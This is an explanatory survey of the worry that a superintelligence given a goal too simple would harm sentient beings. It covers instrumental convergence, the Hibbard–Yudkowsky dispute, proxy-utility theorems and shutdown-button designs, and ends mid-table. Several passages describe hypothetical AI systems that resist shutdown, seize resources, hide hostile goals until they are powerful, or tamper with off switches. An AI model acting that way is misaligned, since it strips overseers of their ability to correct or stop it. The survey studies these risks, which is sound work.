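# Giving a superintelligence human concern for others: the danger of goals too simple to protect sentient beings

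## What the worry is and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Older texts often call this "transhuman intelligence". Since about 2000, some people who think about artificial intelligence have worried about what goals the first superintelligence would have. Several groups may race to build it, and the group that wins may not know how to give it the concern for others that people have. The machine would then pursue some goal much simpler than human values, and might do so effectively enough to cause unintended harm to people, animals and anything else capable of suffering.

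The worry belongs to a young field, AI existential safety. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the field's aim as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. It defines an AI system as aligned if the system behaves according to the values of a particular entity. That entity could be one company or humanity as a whole, and alignment with either could still leave animals such as pigs unprotected.

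### The intelligence explosion

The idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The worry is that it might not meet that condition.

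In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing influences on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Every improvement makes the machine better at finding more improvements, but the easy ones come first, so returns may shrink. They still expected a fast explosion. They believed that software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be a glut of hardware to run many copies at high speed. They also saw no reason for progress to stall at the human level, since humans are the first species to build a technological civilization and may be the least intelligent one that could.

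The point about spare hardware is weaker now because developers of the strongest recent systems have had to compete for chips. But training a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer who has finished training can still run a great many copies at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit that published the 2010 paper and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper expressed little confidence that human-level AI would come within a few decades, and argued only that nobody could rule it out. In *The Problem*, a much later statement, MIRI's researchers say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

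### Goals and utility functions

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* borrows a working definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't restrict what the goals are. The orthogonality thesis is the stronger claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People who expect intelligence to bring benevolence dispute it.

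A final goal (or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. In *Birthing Gods*, part of a series of magazine articles on the future of AI, Mijic gives an example of how the two can differ. A computer scientist writes a self-improving program to crack an "unbreakable" code, expecting it to become a superb mathematician. Instead, it becomes superb at seizing resources, because more computers make the code easier to crack, and it keeps going even though millions of people die as a result. Cracking the code is the program's final goal, and seizing computers is an instrumental goal.

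Mijic takes the general point from Stephen Omohundro, who argued that almost all goal-directed intelligent machines would resist being turned off, try to copy themselves onto other machines, and acquire resources regardless of the danger to others. This tendency of very different final goals to produce the same instrumental goals is now called instrumental convergence.

A utility function makes the idea of a goal exact. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. An agent unsure what its actions will lead to weights each outcome by its probability and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

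$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose $U$ counts only the digits of pi that the agent computes. One plan yields a trillion digits for certain and leaves everyone alive. Another kills everyone and yields a trillion digits with probability 0.99 and two trillion with probability 0.01. The expected totals are 1 trillion and 1.01 trillion, so the agent takes the plan that kills everyone. It does this without any hostility, because human lives don't appear in $U$ and so have zero weight. A one percent gain in expected digits is therefore enough to decide the choice.

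Nobody would want that function, but it is easy to write. Happiness is much harder. Motherboard's *Superintelligence and Fear Mongering* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the trouble: a programmer would have to define the concept in the AI's programming language, and in the end in mathematical operators and addresses in memory. The temptation is to use a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as the number of smiles a camera detects. (Bostrom was describing goals that programmers write out by hand. Developers now shape most AI behaviour by training on data, which changes the difficulty and may or may not remove it.)

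Yudkowsky and colleagues held that human terminal values are extremely complicated, and that people don't notice this by looking inward. Later writers distinguished complexity of value, the claim that what humans value has no short description, from fragility of value, the claim that leaving out one part of it can lose most of the worth of the future. Someone can accept complexity and reject fragility if they think a rough copy of human values would still keep most of what matters.

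### Altruistic priors and sentient beings

In probability theory, a prior is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence. An example on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these arguments took shape, uses a barrel of red and white balls in an unknown mix. Someone who starts by treating every mix as equally likely gives the first ball a 1/2 chance of being red. After $r$ reds in $n$ draws, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next ball a $(r+1)/(n+2)$ chance of being red, so six reds in six draws raise the chance to 7/8. Someone who started out nearly certain that the barrel was half red and half white would hardly change their estimate after the same six draws.

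"Altruistic priors" are the dispositions to care about others that humans bring to a moral question before any reasoning. Most people who see a toddler crawling towards a well feel alarm without having to reason their way to it. The term uses "prior" loosely, since no probabilities are involved, but as with priors in statistics, two minds can draw different conclusions from the same facts because they started in different places. If a new factory will poison a river, a person with ordinary sympathy treats the illness downstream as a reason not to build it. A system that maximizes factory output could predict the illness just as accurately and give it no weight in the decision.

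The analogy may eventually break down. With enough draws from the barrel, most people's estimates converge, whatever they believed at first. One of the main disagreements about this problem is whether enough knowledge and thought would lead an indifferent mind to care.

A sentient being can have experiences that are good or bad for it, such as pleasure and suffering. This includes humans, on most accounts many other animals, and perhaps some future machines. The early texts usually considered a narrower group. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote about human survival and human values and did not mention other animals. Including all sentient beings also makes human concern a less obvious solution, because people care much more about family and neighbours than about chickens.

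### Origins in the transhumanist movement

The worry took shape among transhumanists, who want to improve human capacities through advanced technology. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the first AI safety organizations appeared between 2000 and 2012 with close ties to transhumanism, and over those years the Singularity Institute's mission moved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

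The people who raised this worry had wanted the technology, and many still did. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years "hoping to create AI as quickly as possible" before he recognized that intelligence would not automatically bring good motives. In an early design study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind" would turn out safe or uncaring. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that is benevolent and stays so as it improves itself.

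By 2010 the position was settled enough for Yudkowsky and colleagues to set it out in a few pages. They thought the danger was an AI indifferent to humans, rather than one that resented its low status as a primate might, like the rebellious robots in films. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI may have other uses for them. A superintelligence that harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes would make human survival unlikely, even if it wasn't hostile. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since being destroyed would stop it from reaching its goals. If they were right, good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of good motives.

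Their best-known illustration concerns Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If he were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to, he would refuse it, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them now. Most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided the AI can correctly predict the effects of changing itself. They concluded that adding a conscience to an AI with other preferences was the wrong approach, and that designers had to choose, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly. This stability is reassuring if the AI's first goal is good, but the same reasoning predicts that an AI with a bad goal will refuse correction.

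They did think designers might be able to guarantee what an AI would try to do, even without knowing whether it would succeed. Nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they could tell that it searched for winning positions. The standard for verifying an AI's goals would have to be very high, because a self-improving AI may make a million changes to its own code in a row, and none of them can be catastrophic.

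They preferred an AI that learned human values by observing people, asking them questions or even scanning their brains, and that allowed for what people would think on further reflection. They also opposed writing down today's morality and locking it in, noting that an AI built on the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Michael Anissimov brought the same ideas to a general audience. He was the institute's media director and, according to the Alignment Forum, co-organized its Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012. He also argued in public with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel over a proposed "nanny AI". The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, quotes him in its profile *Michael Anissimov* telling fellow supporters of life extension to put their effort into preventing such threats. He reasoned that life extension had powerful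 economic forces behind it, while everyone expected someone else to handle the risks.

The phrase "altruistic priors" does not appear in Anissimov's Lifeboat special report *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies*, the most likely place to find it in his writing. The report ranks artificial general intelligence first, ahead of mind uploading and giant structures in space. It is undated, but it describes *Crysis*, a video game from 2007, as still to come. Anissimov comes closest to the phrase when he warns that AI could doom everyone "if not given empathic values" and adds that it is up to people to set the "initial conditions" appropriately. This is recognizably the same idea. Other Lifeboat writers put it in terms of feeling. In *AIShield*, a programme for defending against unfriendly AI, Bach, Berleant and Potapov want developers to build machines "with empathy so they feel our pain and share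 our hopes".

### The worry as five claims

Put together, the worry is a chain in which each claim sets up the next.

1. Several developers race to build the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an "arms race" that might go to whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed, and they thought the benefits of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. "Does a race leave developers without the knowledge they need?" examines the evidence.

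2. The winner lacks the knowledge to encode human values. The section on the race takes this up too, and "Are human values complex, and how exact must a copy be?" asks how much there is to encode. "The case for letting the machine work out what people value" presents the reply that nobody has to encode it. In value learning, an AI infers what people value from evidence. Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have it work out what humanity would want, where its wishes agree, if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together.

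3. The winner therefore installs a simpler goal. Ignorance alone doesn't get this far, because a developer who knows what it doesn't know can wait. The race is supposed to explain why it won't. "Do systems trained on human data acquire concern for others?" tests another way out, in which training passes on some of that concern although no one has written it down.

4. The system pursues that goal with great power. For this to happen the goal has to survive the growth in intelligence, as the Gandhi example suggests it would. "The case that greater intelligence brings benevolence" argues that it wouldn't.

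5. The wellbeing of sentient beings is lost, because the goal never mentioned it. "The case that a simple goal destroys what it leaves out" gives the argument for this, and the section on how exact a copy must be tests it. "The case that human values are too narrow to protect all sentient beings" adds that even a perfect copy of human values might fail many of them.

The five claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about a 33 percent chance ($0.8^5$). But the disaster could happen even if some of the claims were false. Mijic's codebreaking program, for example, has a single author who isn't racing anybody. He just wants to be famous, and he gives the program a goal that doesn't take people into account.

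## The case that a simple goal destroys what it leaves out

Claims 3 to 5 rest mostly on one argument. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have made some version of it. More resources would help a powerful agent pursue almost any goal. If its goal leaves out something people care about, the agent has no reason to use resources to protect that thing and has a reason to take the resources it depends on.

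### Why simple goals are easier to build

In the standard example, from *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. He also imagines one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He argues that goals like these would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. Counting paperclips requires a definition of a paperclip and a way to keep count, while looking after people as a good nurse does requires some grasp of pain, dignity and consent, and a way to weigh them when a patient in pain refuses treatment.

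People find such an agent hard to imagine because every mind they have dealt with was human or animal. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI doesn't have to care about any of these.

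Even a simple goal may be hard to give an AI. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk at Google, MIRI's executive director said that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not build a smarter-than-human AI that maximized the amount of diamond in the universe. If he was right, choosing a simple goal that looks harmless gives little protection, because the system could end up with some other goal that nobody chose.

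### Why almost any goal leads to resources and self-protection

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot with a goal as innocent as playing chess would resist shutdown, copy itself and seize resources unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained why it would resist shutdown. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this easily, while members of his lecture audiences have stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

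Some made-up numbers show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and that it would win eight a day for ten years, or 29,200 in all. An engineer plans to unplug it tonight. An attempt to stop her with only a 1 percent chance of working is worth about 292 expected wins, far more than the robot could gain by playing chess all evening. What happens to the engineer matters to the calculation only if it changes the number of wins.

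*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a piece on Omohundro's website, points out that the robot would also benefit from more computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. The robot might make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. It would usually still protect the original, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

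Bostrom generalized these observations into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He discusses five goals it covers: staying in existence, keeping present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He thinks that for software, keeping the final goals matters more than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another pursues the same goals.

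He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners who can inspect them. It might drop part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. More intelligence isn't always useful. The sea squirt, for example, swims as a larva until it finds a good rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. And an agent with powerful rivals, or with technology too poor to exploit new resources efficiently, may lose more than it gains by expanding.

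These exceptions mostly don't apply to a first superintelligence without serious rivals, which is the case people worry about. Bostrom expects that such an agent could build self-replicating space probes, so reaching most of the accessible universe would take little more than one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences and to run computers that planned better uses for the planet. Humans are also made of matter it could use, and they might try to interfere.

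An agent's good behaviour may depend on its circumstances. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. Bostrom says that if it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour will change at once, even though its goal is still the same.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. The program searches only board positions, and being unplugged is not one of them, so it would never consider bribing the engineer, however much computing power it had.

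This seems right about programs like Deep Blue, and MIRI's talk relies on the same fact when it suggests confining a system to a few approved domains that exclude reasoning about its own shutdown. So instrumental convergence arises only in agents whose model of the world includes themselves, their off switch and the people who can reach it. But the most useful systems tend to need such a model. An agent that runs a company's servers has to predict what happens when a machine goes down, and it may itself be running on some of those machines.

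### The dispute over Hibbard's proposal

Maximizing happy humans seems much better than maximizing paperclips. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something close to this, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it for years.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought rules would fail. He wrote that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He preferred to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it.

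Hibbard had already warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values that serve their own interests.

Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He thought that a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile, and that a superintelligence built on it might then fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critic's essay, quotes this passage. Yudkowsky also told an old story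 about a US Army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs of a forest, but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because of when the photographs were taken.

Hibbard replied on a public mailing list on 5 June with three complaints (Hibbard, 2006). He said he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions better than any person, and that it would certainly not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. He also said he had replaced the design in 2004. In the new version, one learning process would keep relearning what humans and human happiness are, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Another would learn behaviour that made those people happy. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that Yudkowsky was assuming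 an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that the AI is its code, not a separate reader who can check the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns matter little compared with a vast number of tiny smiles.

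In a message on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished a system's ability to tell two things apart from its classifying them as its makers would wish. In his example, a system is trained on three human smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus", then meets two more human smiles and three smileys. One rule counts only the human smiles as plus, and another counts the smileys too. Both rules fit all fifteen training examples, and a system following either one could see that a smiley is not a face, so more intelligence doesn't settle which rule it follows. He thought the 2004 design had the same problem, with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smileys.

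Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June that people depend on shared classifications all the time. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn the human consensus wherever there was one, including that a tiny smiley is not a human. He didn't believe that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought making it "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do. Neither man persuaded the other, and Yudkowsky later restated his argument in the essay *Magical Categories*.

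Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard's appeal to intelligence missed the point. If the reward comes from smiles, a system that can tell smiles from happiness still has a reason to produce smiles. But Hibbard's last reply is better than the smiley example makes it seem. His revised system would keep asking people what they meant, so its training set would grow beyond fifteen examples. Whether that works depends on whether people can still correct the system when it first meets a case like the smileys, and Yudkowsky's answer of 6 June is about that moment.

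In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different flaw, which is that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, and called it moot now that he had admitted the real error. The flaw he admitted is more serious than a bad smile detector, because it arises even if the AI recognizes satisfaction perfectly. The goal covers how satisfied people are but leaves out whether they are still recognizably themselves.

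Hibbard said that a newer paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, replaced the old idea. He records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave the paper its prize for the best work on AI safety at a conference in December 2012. The institute also made him a research associate that month.

### A genie with one moral theory

Philosophers have spent centuries on what a good world would be like, so a designer might borrow one of their theories instead of inventing a goal. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test this idea with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them precisely, throughout the universe, until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will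 adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders so literally that, told to polish a dish, it polishes it as thin as paper.

If you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it might cover the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best possible moment. If you limit the goal to human pleasure, it could rebuild human brains to get the most pleasure from lying still on the ground. This is because, on the neuroscientific account Muehlhauser and Helm cite, a sensation is not pleasant in itself, and certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add the pleasure to it. If you tell the genie to minimize human suffering, it could kill everyone painlessly.

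One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict, so a superintelligence with the safer-sounding goal of giving people what they want might find it easier to rewire everybody to want something simple to provide. Hibbard described nearly the same failure that year.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules don't work much better. If the rules sit outside the AI's goals, it will treat them as obstacles, and it could delete them or build a second machine without them. If they are part of its goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Learning from examples brings back the problem of the army's tanks. They concede that they can't show every moral theory would fail, and list more than ten they didn't test.

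Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment depends on the genie being enormously powerful and, more importantly, completely literal. A human assistant told to reduce suffering in a hospital would not kill the patients, because she would know what the hospital meant and want to do it. Muehlhauser and Helm assume that a machine would not have this common sense unless someone built it in. People who expect a machine to work out human values for itself reject that assumption, at least for machines told to follow what people mean.

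Muehlhauser and Helm then cite psychology experiments to argue that people can't just say what they value. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's smile, though he had picked the solemn woman. In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of the brain of a patient whose hemispheres had been surgically separated. He stood up and walked off, and when they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

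The survey also covers studies of moral judgement in which the smell of fresh bread or a trace of stink spray changed people's verdicts. Such experiments have replicated poorly, so they add little. The evidence from neuroscience is more useful. It suggests that the brain values actions in at least two ways. A "model-free" system repeats whatever worked before, and a "model-based" system predicts where an action would lead. Both keep adjusting, and the brain usually measures value against a shifting reference point, such as what a person already owns.

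All this supports the claim that people would struggle to write down their values more strongly than the claim that those values are complicated. Most people can't state the grammar of their own language either, but children learn it from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the model-based system might contain a fairly consistent utility function, hidden by the cruder system's influence on behaviour. They recommend working from the values people would hold after reflection, as CEV does. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, also thinks the problem can be solved, though not simply, and advises that an AI learn human values in detail and build on them. So these writers object more to short, hand-written goals than to machines that learn.

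### The mathematics of an incomplete goal

In a passage that MIRI quotes in its talk, Russell writes that if a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens and how bad the results are.

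In their model the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each is the amount of something a person values, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every one of them. Resources are limited: only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so having more of everything eventually becomes impossible. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall. The person can't list everything they value, so they give a robot a proxy utility $\tilde U$ that names only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The robot then solves

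$$\max_s \ \tilde U(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0,\ \ s_i \ge b_i.$$

The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

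Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The owner includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose (these starting numbers are only an illustration) that the site begins with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5, so an owner who checked early would see an improvement. Utility then falls, ending near 14.1, with about 7.07 units each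 of revenue and engagement and no diversity or wellbeing.

How much is lost at the end depends on how the goods combine. Take 100 units of resources to split among four goods, with nothing able to fall below zero. The best split is 25 each. Now suppose that the proxy names some of the goods, treats those alike and omits the rest. The outcomes under two ways of measuring value are:

| Goods the proxy names | Units of each named good | Value as the sum of square roots | Value as the product |
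|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 390,625 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

In both columns, leaving out one good drives that good to zero, as the theorem requires. In the first column, where total value is a sum of square roots, it falls by about 13 percent, because larger amounts of the other goods partly make up for the loss. In the second, where total value is a product, it falls to zero. The gap widens with more goods. If there were a hundred and the proxy missed one, the sum would fall by only half a percent, while the product would still be zero.

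A person can have a good life without ever hearing music, but no amount of music makes up for having no oxygen. For the argument for disaster to hold, a goal only has to omit one good that is like oxygen. The survival of people is an obvious candidate, since most other human goods need someone alive to enjoy them. A goal that covered survival and missed something more like music would do limited harm. Much of the dispute over whether value is fragile is about how many human values are like oxygen.

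The second theorem deals with attributes that can get much worse before they reach a limit. Suppose the fourth good is clean water, and a negative amount means pollution. Polluting the water by $D$ units frees $D$ units of resources for the three named goods. If each unit of pollution subtracts one unit of value, the total value is $\sqrt{3(100 + D)} - D$. This is 17.3 at $D = 0$, about $-75$ at $D = 100$, and about $-943$ at $D = 1{,}000$. The robot pollutes as much as the lower limit allows, so this time the result is a disaster even when total value is the sum of the values of the separate goods.

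Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under a fairly general condition. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to any level, however low, as long as the floor on some omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, the robot can optimize at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. The condition is met if extra amounts of each good matter less and less relative to the resources they use, and some technical requirements also hold. This second theorem doesn't cover the four-goods table, because the floor there is zero.

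The paper's first remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the four goods start at 60, 10, 5 and 25 units, and the robot has to leave the fourth at 25. It can only redistribute the other 75 units, so it gives each of the first three goods 25, and the sum of square roots rises from about 18.1 to 20. Under this restriction, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the restriction is hard to impose on a long list of things nobody has named, and it may not be desirable. A conference reviewer pointed out that if the proxy doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree back to its starting height (NeurIPS, 2020).

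Their other remedy is for the human to keep changing the proxy. This gives no guarantee if the robot may waste resources, because in the worst case it destroys an unnamed good for almost no gain, and the best policy is to switch it off at once. So they assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted good only to get more of a named one. The human names the goods where a little more would help most for the resources it uses (in the square-root example, the scarcest ones), lets the robot improve them for a while, and then chooses again. Small enough steps are guaranteed to help. If the human also uses the first remedy, naming the most and least urgent goods each time and holding the rest fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

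The same reviewer noted that choosing the right goods at each step requires knowing the true utility function, and someone who knew it could simply give it to the robot. The method may also not suit a superintelligence, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and doesn't interfere with people changing its proxy. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that an agent with a fixed goal would interfere.

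Other reviewers questioned the model itself. One thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility always rises with every attribute, and that the theorems only formalized simple intuitions. Another objected that no AI had the general abilities the model assumes, which was a fairer complaint in 2020 than it is now. The same reviewer doubted that a single number can represent human preferences at all, a question that is still unsettled.

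### Capping or softening the goal

An agent may keep acquiring resources even if its designer asks for only 32 paperclips, rather than as many as possible, so that it will stop there. Bostrom considers this goal and points out that an agent that maximizes expected utility can't be perfectly sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It can use spare resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, it will keep checking and acquire more resources to do so.

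MIRI's talk makes the same argument with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom gets no reward for extra water, but if it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it can still raise its expected score by fetching more buckets, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Capping the score doesn't limit how much effort the broom will put into that last fraction of a percent. Mickey also cares about not flooding the workshop and not killing anyone, but he left those concerns out of the broom's utility.

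One way to soften the goal is to penalize the agent for effort, which Bostrom's wording allows. Suppose each check removes nine tenths of the broom's remaining doubt and carries a penalty of 0.0001 units of utility. The first check cuts the doubt from 0.001 to 0.0001, a gain of 0.0009, so it is worth making. The second would gain only 0.00009, less than the penalty, so the broom stops. Capping can therefore work in principle if the penalty covers everything the broom might use up or damage. If it covered only buckets, the broom could still flood the workshop with a hose. To penalize everything that matters, the designer must again either list what people value or penalize every kind of change, as with the tree.

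Another way is to have the broom accept any plan with, say, a 99 percent chance of success instead of searching for the best one. This removes the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't rule them out. Flooding the building also has a more than 99 percent chance of filling the cauldron, and the goal gives the broom no reason to prefer a less extreme plan. MIRI calls the problem of making a system that doesn't try too hard "mild optimization" and treats it as an open research problem.

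The designer might accept that the goal will be wrong and rely on an off switch. The broom's incentive is then to prevent anyone from using it. If the designer instead rewards the broom for being suspended whenever someone presses a button, the broom has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. MIRI describes an attempt to remove both incentives by adding a correction $\theta$ to the score for being suspended:

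$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a]$$

This makes the best expected score the same whether the button is on or off, so the broom gains nothing by tampering with the button. But the broom then behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button. It would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build a helper that ignored the button. MIRI wanted a system that people could switch over at will, that had no incentive to control the switch, and that would protect the switch from accidental damage. At the time of the talk, MIRI knew of no design that met all three requirements.

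MIRI presented this as a reason for more research on such designs, and did not claim that they were impossible. The difficulty applies specifically to agents that maximize an expected score. The talk mentions the alternative of building systems that achieve goals without doing so.

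## The case for letting the machine work out what people value

A person can leave someone "the contents of my house" in a will without listing them. Some AI researchers think developers could similarly give a machine human values without writing them down. The machine's goal would be to serve whatever people value, and part of its job would be to find out what that is. A developer in a hurry would need to know how to specify that search, which requires much less knowledge than listing everything it should find.

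A will that leaves someone the contents of a house works only if the house has contents and the executor means to carry out the will. Similarly, for an AI to follow people's values, there has to be some fact about what people value, and the AI has to learn that fact and act on it. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hibbard was mostly about whether the AI would act on it, since a machine can understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the different goal they built into it. So the proposals are as much about motivating the machine to act on people's values as about having it learn them.

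### A goal that can be mistaken

Yudkowsky made an early attempt in his 2001 design study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He started from the problem that an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, which the Gandhi example later illustrated. An AI with three final goals would stop its programmers from deleting one, because a future self that worked for only two would achieve less by its present standards.

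An AI has no reason to shield its instrumental goals from new information. If it hands out umbrellas to keep people dry, it will stop when it learns that the umbrellas leak. Yudkowsky wanted final goals to behave the same way. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does. Rewriting the description to make it easier to satisfy would only give the AI a false belief about Friendliness, without changing what Friendliness is.

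His worked example shows how much a programmer's word could count. The AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that some action X is Friendly. It also has a view about how often programmers comment and how often they get it wrong. Spread over 100,000 possible worlds, its beliefs look like this:

| | Programmers call X Friendly | Programmers call X unFriendly | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
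| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

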